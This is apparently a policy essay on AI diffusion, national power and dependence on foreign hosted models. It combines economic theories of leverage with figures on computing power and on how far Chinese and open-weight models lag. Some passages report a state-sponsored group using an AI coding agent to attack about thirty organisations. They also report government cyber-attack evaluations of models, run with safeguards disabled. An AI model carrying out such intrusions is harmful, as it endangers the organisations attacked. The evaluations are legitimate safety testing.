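Cost should be less of an obstacle with AI, at least for an army that can rent or download a model. How well an army adopts AI would then depend more on its organisation. But an army that rents its model may not be able to rely on it in a war its supplier opposes, whereas the buyer of an aircraft carrier faced that risk only with spare parts.

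Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the diffusion theory to war in *Engines of Power*. Using electricity as their historical case, they expect AI to change armed forces broadly but after a delay, and to favor those backed by strong civilian industry. This seems right for supply, maintenance and planning, but it fits less well where a single capability matters immediately, such as finding submarines.

### How slowly AI might spread

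The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about speed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, and argue that fast progress in methods need not speed up adoption. Organisations have to change how they work, and they have good reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a sepsis-prediction tool sold by the health-records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

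Ding says the American national security community's main counterargument is that AI will improve itself and break the historical pattern. On this view, a country could suddenly have the equivalent of a hundred million programmers able to carry out cyberattacks. In December 2024, Ding replied that people would still have to deploy and monitor these systems and reorganise their work around them, but added that neither side was definitively wrong.

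METR's later evidence of faster research at Anthropic only partly strengthens the counterargument, because the evidence is about invention and Ding's reply is about adoption. Cyberattacks are an exception to the argument that adoption matters more, since they need only one competent unit and a good enough model.

### What three cases can prove

Ding knew how each of the three industrial revolutions had ended before choosing the technology that explained it. Ding's doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), considers iron, the steam engine and the factory system as general-purpose technologies for the first revolution and settles on iron. For the second, it relies mainly on interchangeable manufacturing. The standard examples of general-purpose technologies are the steam engine, electricity and the computer, so in two of the three cases the technology that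 mattered most to Ding's account was not the famous one. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a less conspicuous technology might decide which country comes out ahead this time.

Drezner makes a broader version of this complaint, that the theory is of little use if nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding answers that patents give an early indication. For example, machine-learning patents draw citations from a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents do. This is a fair reply for AI, though it shows only that AI has many uses, not how long they will take to spread.

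Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen see a similar problem with the institutions. If a country's training system counts as good because technology spread there, the theory can't be proved wrong. Ding concedes that the book does not specify which institutions work, and says their form has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, while their function has stayed the same. The statistical analysis helps with this problem because it measures training separately from the spread of computers.

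David Kang explains the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. China has four times the American population and could match it with a quarter of American output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer to the United States in the 1990s than China has now. Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's and its GDP per head about 85 per cent, while China's GDP is around 65 per cent of America's.

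Those two figures for Japan cannot both use the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85 per cent of American income per head, its economy would have been a little over 40 per cent as large. The 71 per cent figure presumably reflects the strong yen of the time, which makes the comparison with China less informative than it seems. Ding also accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stagnation. The case still counts against leading-sector theory, since leading in electronics plainly wasn't enough, but it is weaker evidence that a shortage of software engineers held Japan back.

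### If AI can do the engineer's job

AI most directly challenges the theory's emphasis on engineers. Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because few people knew how to redesign them. A capable AI model might do that kind of redesign in any country that can pay for it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that AI can ease skill shortages in developing countries, but warns that the gains are neither equal nor guaranteed.

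The evidence so far suggests that people who already have skills still gain more from AI. Complexity Science Hub reports that inexperienced programmers use AI the most, but experienced ones get the productivity gains. An OECD paper, *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI*, finds that firms that adopt AI are more productive partly because they already had better people and technology. Another, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), lists low levels of education among the barriers in poorer countries. But the programming data end in early 2025, when models needed much more supervision than they do now.

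Ding allows that the relevant skills may change, and that using AI agents may come to depend more on communicating clearly than on engineering. That change would make Ding's prediction that the United States will win harder to defend, because the prediction rests heavily on America's greater capacity to train engineers. If models supply the engineering, the advantage may pass to whichever country has the fewest obstacles to changing how its institutions work, which can't be measured by counting universities. Ding's claim that diffusion matters more than invention could still hold, because a model that designs a better hospital still can't make the doctors, insurers and regulators agree to it.

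### A technology that its owner can switch off

All of Ding's historical technologies were hard to take back once another country had them. Britain tried to keep its machinery to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machines until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 anyway and helped set up a successful mill in Rhode Island. Once it was running, the British government had no way to stop it. Similarly, a country that bought generators and trained people to maintain them could keep producing electricity even if it fell out with the country that had invented them.

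When a country uses a hosted foreign model, the model and the computers that run it stay abroad. Wei and Solingen ask in general terms whether dependence on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks, but Ding's response to the reviews does not address this. Elsewhere, Ding argues that no country will have the only frontier firms in a field as broad as AI. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of permanent exclusion, especially while Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but it is less reassuring about a sudden interruption. By Ding's account, organisations take years to rebuild their work around a new technology, whereas an order to cut off a hosted service can take effect within days.

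A country's ordinary engineers could also matter for a reason that Ding's historical argument does not rely on. If a ministry loses access to an American model, it helps to have engineers who can install an open-weight one and repair whatever stops working. The countries that are best at spreading AI may therefore also be the hardest to threaten with a loss of access, provided that they have enough chips of their own to run the replacement models.

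## When relying on another country's AI gives that country leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman developed a theory of this kind of leverage in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe in mind. By 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied only a small share of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have caused a crisis in Bulgaria but done little harm to Germany. Germany could therefore ask for political favours without making an explicit threat.

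Hirschman called this the "influence effect". It is stronger when the weaker country gains more from the trade and when finding other partners would be slower and more painful. Exporters who stand to lose their living add to it by pressing their own government to give way. The economist Barry Eichengreen recalls that the book received almost no attention, and that its ideas have returned now that governments openly use trade for strategic ends.

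An AI model is hard to replace mostly because getting another one working takes time. If a tax ministry, an army and the banks have all rebuilt their work around one foreign model, their staff will probably be the first to urge the government to concede to the supplier country's demands.

Such dependence can arise without anyone planning it. Hirschman thought that ordinary trade between big and small countries already created the potential for one to gain power over the other, and that Germany had first turned to its neighbours out of economic need. A ministry that picks an American model simply because it is the best on the market may give the US government leverage it did not seek.

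*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) argues that dependence does not by itself give a supplier political influence. A supplier in a strong position can already charge a high price. To get a political concession as well, it has to offer something in return, such as a discount, and that makes sense only if it values the concession more than the customer minds making it. If a supplier would pay up to $1 billion for a vote at the United Nations and the customer would want $3 billion to cast it, they will not make a deal, however dependent the customer is.

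This is a good objection when one actor sets both the price and the political terms. With hosted AI, companies set the price, and competition between them probably leaves customers with much of the benefit. The American government can threaten to take that benefit away because the companies have not already captured it by charging more.

### Denial and surveillance

Hirschman's theory is mostly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look instead at networks, which tend to develop a few hubs that are far better connected than the rest. A state that controls a hub can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could see into every cell.

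To get leverage from a hub on its territory, a state also needs legal authority over the company that runs it, and institutions that can give the company orders. In financial messaging, the system banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together had both, so they could monitor other countries and exclude them. On the internet, the United States didn't have to ask its allies before requiring the main companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that those companies shut another state out.

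Since the June 2026 order, hosted AI has by this test looked more like financial messaging than like the internet. Unlike with financial messaging, though, Washington does not need its allies to agree.

A country whose companies host AI models may gain more from watching what foreign users do than from cutting off their access. An army that asks a hosted model to check its supply plans sends those plans to the developer's servers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski relate the company's account, which covers the operation from reconnaissance to the sorting of stolen data. The case shows that a developer can follow what a foreign state does with its model, but not that the American government reads its allies' requests. Some contracts also limit what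 the developer may keep.

The two effects also weaken each other. A government that cuts a country off can no longer monitor it. If a government is caught monitoring, every customer has a reason to leave, and the government can't cut off those that do.

Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, applies both effects to computing power as well, noting that three American companies hold well over 60 per cent of the world market for large-scale cloud services. A country that runs an open-weight model on rented American servers no longer depends on the model's developer, but the US government still has leverage over it.

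### Influence through content

A supplier can also affect what a country does without making threats. Ereli draws on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of "structural power", the ability to shape the framework in which others make choices, often without their noticing. A model that drafts a country's lesson plans, legal summaries and ministerial briefings could give its supplier some of this power.

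GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan. South Korea denies that there is any dispute, and according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), the answer spurred Korean efforts to build national models. But Japan does claim the islets, so GPT-4 was right that the two countries disagree. A government may want a national model to control what its citizens read as much as to protect them from foreign influence.

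The evidence is better that models differ by origin and can shift opinions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues had various models describe many political figures and found that Western and Chinese models judged them differently. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued more for that side and also moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

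That was a single session on a question few people feel strongly about, and neither study shows an effect on any country's policy. The opinions in a model are also usually the developer's rather than the government's. China is a partial exception, because its rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Running a model at home does not remove this kind of influence, because the model's content is built into its weights. But the operator can retrain the model, or a government can build one for its own region. Yew and colleagues mention SEA-LION, a Singaporean model whose supporters say it handles Indonesian languages better than the leading corporate models. Chatham House warns of a cruder pressure, closer to a threat, in which countries that align themselves with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards and values against their own preferences.

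### What a cut-off would cost

An invented example shows how the gain from a model and the difficulty of replacing it combine. A country produces $1,000 billion a year. A hosted American frontier model adds 2 per cent, or $20 billion, after subtracting what the country pays for it. An open-weight model running on the country's own chips would add 1.6 per cent, or $16 billion.

If Washington orders the developer to stop serving the country on 1 January, the country has no AI for the three months it takes to install the open-weight model. It uses that model for the other nine months, so its gain that year is 9/12 × $16 billion, or $12 billion. If switching takes nine months, the gain is only $4 billion.

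| Gain over the year | Three months to switch | Nine months to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, no cut-off | $20bn | $20bn |
| Open-weight model from the start | $16bn | $16bn |
| Frontier model, cut off on 1 January | $12bn | $4bn |
| No AI | $0 | $0 |

Let p be the chance of a cut-off each year. With three months to switch, relying on the frontier model brings an expected gain of 20 − 8p, in billions of dollars. This beats the certain 16 of the open-weight model if p is below 50 per cent. With nine months to switch, the expected gain is 20 − 16p, and p has to be below 25 per cent. In general, if the frontier model adds F, the fallback adds B and switching takes a fraction s of the year, relying on the frontier model is better when

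p < (F − B) / (F − B + sB)

Even after June 2026, few governments would put the chance of an ally permanently cutting them off as high as 25 per cent a year. On these numbers, most countries should use the foreign model, and going without AI to stay independent is the worst choice in every case.

The supplier's leverage is how much the country would give up to avoid a cut-off. In the first year after a cut-off, the country would lose $8 billion if switching to an open-weight model took three months and $16 billion if it took nine. If it had already installed and tested the model, it could switch in one month and would lose $5.3 billion. Compared with a nine-month switch, this preparation would reduce the first-year loss by two-thirds, and the country could keep using the better model until a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent a year, the preparation is worth about $1.1 billion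 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate a far lower cost for the domestic capacity to run open-weight models, though capacity on that scale might serve a government rather than a whole economy.

After the 1973 oil crisis, industrial countries created the International Energy Agency and required its members to hold emergency oil reserves, as Just Security recounts. Countries can store model weights for a similar reason. Using the weights doesn't deplete them, as it does oil, but they do go out of date.

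The example counts only output, but three months without AI could do much more harm during a war or a wave of cyberattacks. A government that wants a concession will also wait to cut off access until the loss would hurt most, so the average yearly chance of a cut-off is a poor guide to the chance of one in a crisis.

The example also leaves out threats that the supplier never has to carry out. If a country always gives in, Washington has no need to cut it off, so the chance of a cut-off is close to zero. Under the formula, complete reliance is then the best choice, even though this country is the least able to resist. A long record of uninterrupted service is consistent with a supplier that never uses its leverage, but also with one that uses it all the time.

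### The frontier premium

The $4 billion difference between the two models in the example is the frontier premium, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) defines as the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The following results come from keeping the three-month switch and changing only what the open-weight model adds.

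| Open-weight model adds | Frontier premium | Highest yearly chance of a cut-off worth accepting | First-year loss if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $10bn | 80% | $12.5bn |
| $16bn | $4bn | 50% | $8bn |
| $19bn | $1bn | 17% | $5.75bn |

The more useful a foreign model is compared with the alternatives, the more sense it makes to rely on it and the more harmful it would be to lose it. A government can therefore be right to rely on American AI and still lose power to the United States by doing so.

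Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe four scenarios for middle powers, which have substantial resources but no frontier developer of their own. The scenarios differ in the size of the premium and the speed of progress at the frontier.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

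In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Progress depends on access to huge amounts of compute, developers learn to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and only some countries have access to them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the best hope for some middle powers in this scenario is to control something American AI depends on, and they consider that control valuable in almost every scenario.

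Hirschman's theory suggests how leverage would differ in the other three cases. If progress is slow and the premium is large, a supplier could grant different customers different models, but they would have time to build a substitute. If the premium is small, a supplier of models has little to withhold, so countries would compete on how well they use AI, as Ding's theory of diffusion predicts. If progress were also fast, a slow adopter could fall behind even if no one denied it anything, and chip suppliers would have more leverage than model suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the speed of progress and the size of the premium are also linked, because progress that depends on enormous amounts of compute tends to be fast and to favour the leader.

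Späth argues that open models have consistently come close to frontier performance within months, and calls this the great equaliser, "for now". Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks that even a small gap may be enough to put firms at a disadvantage. High-frequency traders spend heavily to gain microseconds, and firms in other industries could similarly lose to competitors with slightly better AI.

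Both can be right, because the premium depends on the task. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on cyberattacks. In a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But when asked to exploit flaws in a web browser's engine, it never ran code of its own choosing in 41 attempts, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these results, add that the evaluators had disabled the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for an ordinary customer.

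A supplier can also gain an advantage by making foreigners wait for new models. Delay is a milder sanction than a cut-off and easier to pass off as caution. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes a two-month head start that a few American firms had with the most capable model in the spring of 2026. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, a country that always gets new models two months late will always have models about two-thirds as capable as the best. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* expects such arrangements to become normal, with wide access to ordinary models and increasingly selective access to the best.

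### Measures of AI sovereignty

Clancy and Naugle propose two ratios, each between 0 and 1, that governments can use to measure their progress in becoming harder to threaten. The first is the computing power a country controls divided by all the computing power it uses, both in zettaFLOPS (10²¹ calculations a second). The second is the number of its own frontier models divided by the number available to it, counted for each generation of models. They measure national power in AI separately, by total computing power and by the number of frontier models in the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations.

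Clancy and Naugle call these measures notional, and the ratios can mislead. Suppose a country controls 2 zettaFLOPS and rents 8 from abroad, giving it a sovereignty score of 0.2. If the foreign supplier cuts it off, the country loses four-fifths of its computing power, but its score rises to the maximum of 1 because it controls all that remains. The ratios make sense only alongside the totals, which is presumably why Clancy and Naugle report both. The measures also don't account for more efficient training methods, so a country that learned to do more with the same chips would look no stronger.

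Singh and Sengupta, whose rule for openness weighs the benefits of foreign technology against exposure, build a broader index for a government planning its spending:

S = w_D D + w_C C + w_M M + w_N N

D is control over data, C is computing infrastructure, M is control over models, and N is how well AI reflects local languages and values. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Spending on each brings diminishing returns. Control over models scores extra when data and computing power are both strong, because each is of little use without the other.

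The government chooses the weights, so it can improve its score by giving little weight to the areas where it is weak. Adding the terms together is also questionable, because with equal weights, a country that scores 0.8 on data, models and values but has no computing power still gets 0.6, even though it can't run any AI models. Singh and Sengupta apply the model to India and the Gulf states, but they don't calculate the index for any of them, so nobody yet knows whether it would predict which countries cope with a cut-off.

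Both approaches measure what a country controls, but not how long it would take to replace what it doesn't control. In the worked example, the replacement time determined whether the loss was $8 billion or $16 billion. A government could find out its own replacement time without spending much by moving a ministry to the fallback model for a week and seeing what stopped working.

### When the supplier depends on its customers

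Dependence is usually mutual, and many liberal scholars of international relations think this restrains the stronger side. According to Farrell and Newman, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected networks to have several hubs and the imbalances between countries to shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that networks keep producing lopsided hubs and the imbalances last.

An essay from the research group Forethought advises middle powers to use mutual dependence to protect their access to AI. It recommends that they use frontier AI widely, so that developers would lose more by cutting them off, and that they host data centres and invest in AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access. It also recommends that they be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses them its models, though it concedes that this is well outside current politics.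 The essay even suggests giving allies the means to disable American data centres if access ends.

Wide adoption alone seems a weak defence against a cut-off. Suppose the country in the example pays American developers $3 billion a year. A cut-off would cost them $3 billion and the country $8 billion, but the officials who order it would bear neither loss. Developers could lobby against it, and *Digital Disintegration* portrays them as "digital warlords" who set the terms of access, but in June 2026 the American government overruled one developer. The reaction of other countries might deter Washington. If twenty of them moved to Chinese or open-weight models after the first cut-off, the developers would lose far more money and the United States far more influence.

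Chips give stronger counter-leverage, but it works slowly because data centres can run for years on the chips they already contain. If the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea answered a cut-off by stopping deliveries, the United States would be affected mainly when it next needed to expand its computing capacity. If AI progress is fast, the United States might be much further ahead by then. Forethought therefore wants guarantees early, before the United States can do without its allies' support.

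China is in a better position because it has leverage of its own. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter), Farrell argues that the United States is no longer the only power with chokepoints, and cites the American secretary of state's complaint that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths. Most middle powers have nothing comparable, but they may be more determined. In *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman revised his earlier theory by pointing out that the weaker country in a lopsided relationship thinks about it constantly, while the stronger one hardly does. The weaker country may therefore work harder to escape the relationship than the stronger one works to maintain it.

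### GPS, encryption and COCOM

Satellite navigation supports Hirschman's second thoughts. The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, which could cause errors of up to 100 metres. European governments worried that Washington might degrade the signal or cut it off in a crisis, and in 2002 they committed to building their own system, Galileo, despite American objections. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal in this way. Galileo began its first services in 2016, after Europe had spent billions of euros, and phones in Europe now typically use both systems at once.

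The possibility of losing GPS was enough to make customers build a replacement, even though the cut-off never came. Galileo took 14 years and could still do the same job as GPS, but a frontier model that arrived 14 years late would be obsolete. GPS is also a one-way broadcast, so its owner learns nothing about the people using it, whereas the owner of a hosted model does learn about its users.

US export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed faster, because the product was easy to replace. For much of the decade, American companies could generally sell foreigners only software with weak 40-bit keys, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one of these keys in eight days. Foreign companies sold stronger products. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, and the US government relaxed most of the controls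 the following year.

The same controls also produced a clear case of the panopticon effect. The American software company Lotus won permission to export 64-bit keys by making 24 bits of each key available to the American government, which then had to guess only the remaining 40. In 1997 the Swedish press revealed that members of parliament and tax officials were using this version. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, as with encryption software, but few organisations can train a substitute for the best hosted models.

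COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the precedent for denying countries technology on a large scale. From about 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies used it to keep militarily useful technology from communist countries. The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers and remained years behind. But COCOM relied on every member to enforce it, and in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. A hosted AI model is harder to smuggle than a machine tool, though someone could still steal its weights.

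COCOM's export controls probably weakened the Soviet Union, but they gave the West little influence over Soviet policy, because Moscow could not lose access to computers it had never been able to buy. Washington faces the same choice with AI. It can withhold its best models from a country, or let that country come to depend on them and then threaten to cut off access, but it cannot do both at once with the same model.

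## Measurements of computing power and of the gap between countries' models

The United States has little leverage over a country that can easily find chips and models elsewhere. How easy that is depends on who holds the world's AI chips and how far the alternatives to American models lag.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch estimates where they go from customs records and adds the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

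An older method is to list individual data centres and add up their computing power. In May 2025 Epoch AI used it to estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China 15 per cent. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the dataset behind this estimate, estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

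Smuggling makes China's total more uncertain. Researchers often count computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought chips worth between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 per cent. If only the smuggling estimate changes, China's share could be from 9 to 17 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the United States has about four times as much computing power as China.

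The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. The consultancy BCG (2026) compares the electrical capacity of all data centres, and finds over 50 gigawatts in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the European Union. By this measure the United States has only about 1.6 times China's capacity. But the totals include ordinary servers that store emails and run websites, because BCG lacked comparable figures for AI alone. BCG also cites another analysis, which estimates that American AI computing power is eight times China's. The difference in units probably explains why BCG thinks China is closing the gap in computing power while Epoch's data show the American share rising.

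### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI calculates from records of chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That is nearly as much as is located in the United States. Other American firms, such as SpaceX, also own large data centres, so American companies probably own a large amount of computing power abroad.

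Two widely used figures for the combined United States and Chinese share of computing power differ. Woodward and Rogoyski give 90 per cent, taken from the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026, while Epoch's shares for the two countries add up to only 82 per cent. The difference may arise because a count by location assigns an American company's data centre in Ireland to Ireland, whereas a count by ownership assigns it to the United States.

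Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same divergence between ownership and location along the rest of the supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Swiss companies are active in nine of these, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are active in one element, while four have activity in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither having companies active in an element nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control. For example, Ireland can regulate a data centre on its territory, but the US government can give orders to the data centre's American owner.

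Computing power can also be counted by who uses it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. If a Chinese company rents chips from an American firm's data centre in Malaysia, those chips count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed them when it made the estimate in April 2026. China may therefore have had more computing power available than either the chips on its territory or the chips its companies bought would suggest, though the American government could cut off the rented part.

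### How fast the total is growing

A country has to keep buying chips just to hold its share of the world's AI computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The world's total stock of AI computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, a country that starts with 10 per cent of the total and buys nothing would have less than 4 per cent a year later.

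Old chips fall behind newer ones faster than this suggests. Epoch also estimates how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6 times over the same year, largely because newer chips are much better at running agents. Two countries with equal raw computing power could therefore run very different numbers of agents, depending on when they bought their chips.

### Money and models

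Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to one, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures from Stanford's index. These figures leave out spending by the Chinese state, whose venture funds BCG describes as sizeable. Capital spending by the largest technology companies is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the American lead is a little over six to one. The lead in the number of models is far smaller. *2026 AI Index*, by AI Info Trend, reports that Stanford counted 50 leading models released in 2025 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

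| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2025 | over 50 GW | 31 GW | 1.6 | BCG |
| Leading models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 | AI Info Trend |
| Technology companies' capital spending, 2025 | over $400bn | $63bn | 6 | BCG |
| New AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 | *US vs China* |

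China appears to have nearly caught up on the measures at the top of this table and to be far behind on those at the bottom, so selective citation can support either conclusion. For AI specifically, the ratio of about seven to one in computing power is the best guide, because it is based on a count of the chips themselves and two other estimates are fairly close to it. The count of models is the least informative, since it gives a minor release the same weight as the best model in the world.

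### How many months behind

Researchers express a gap in months by giving many models the same tests and finding when the leading country's best model first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI combines many tests into one general index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on that index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

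The uncertainty is large, however. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148 to 159. The bottom is below the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the top is level with GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi K2.6. Other models' intervals are skewed in the same direction, so some of the error probably cancels out in a comparison. But the lag of a single model is still a rough figure, and an average across several models is more reliable.

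The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, uses its own set of benchmarks. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks. The figure for Chinese models in general comes from Epoch, as Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited it in congressional testimony.

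| Which models | What the tests cover | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, average since 2023 | General ability | 7 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | about 8 | CAISI, spring 2026 |
| Best open-weight, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI, summer 2026 |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

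Chinese models trail by an average of seven months and open-weight models by only four, although the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. One reason is that the seven-month average goes back to 2023, when Chinese models performed much worse relative to American ones. The measured gap also depends on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while on AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a model released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the best model available at the time.

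As of late 2026, the gap seems roughly stable in months. In cyber skills, it narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months by June 2026, but Epoch AI's October figure suggests that the narrowing has stopped. AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. On general ability, Epoch earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months, compared with four now. These differences are too small, and the tests too varied, to show that the gap is growing.

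If progress is speeding up, a lag that is stable in months means a widening gap in capability. These lags are measured from public release dates, so they understate the lead of anyone who gets a model early, as the American government and selected companies did with Claude Mythos in April 2026.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI published their joint tests of the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

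One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the engine to running code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table's ExploitBench average for American models comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

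| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Most capable closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Ran code of its own choosing, out of 41 tasks | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack only once, but even a low success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network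 contains a deliberate route for the attack, and it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well get the attacker caught. Repetition also might not help with the hardest browser exploits, since Kimi K3 never completed one.

The American models ran with their safeguards switched off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The institutes place models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale is especially uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

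Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier in more general tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that it ranked third on an independent index, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. It beat the OpenAI model on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself selected.

### From chips to power

None of these figures shows that AI resources make a state powerful. Germany, Japan and France used to lead in supercomputing, but Epoch finds that they now play marginal roles in AI clusters, mainly because the big technology companies are American. Their shares of the world's most advanced computing collapsed within a few years, but their influence over other states probably didn't fall nearly as far.

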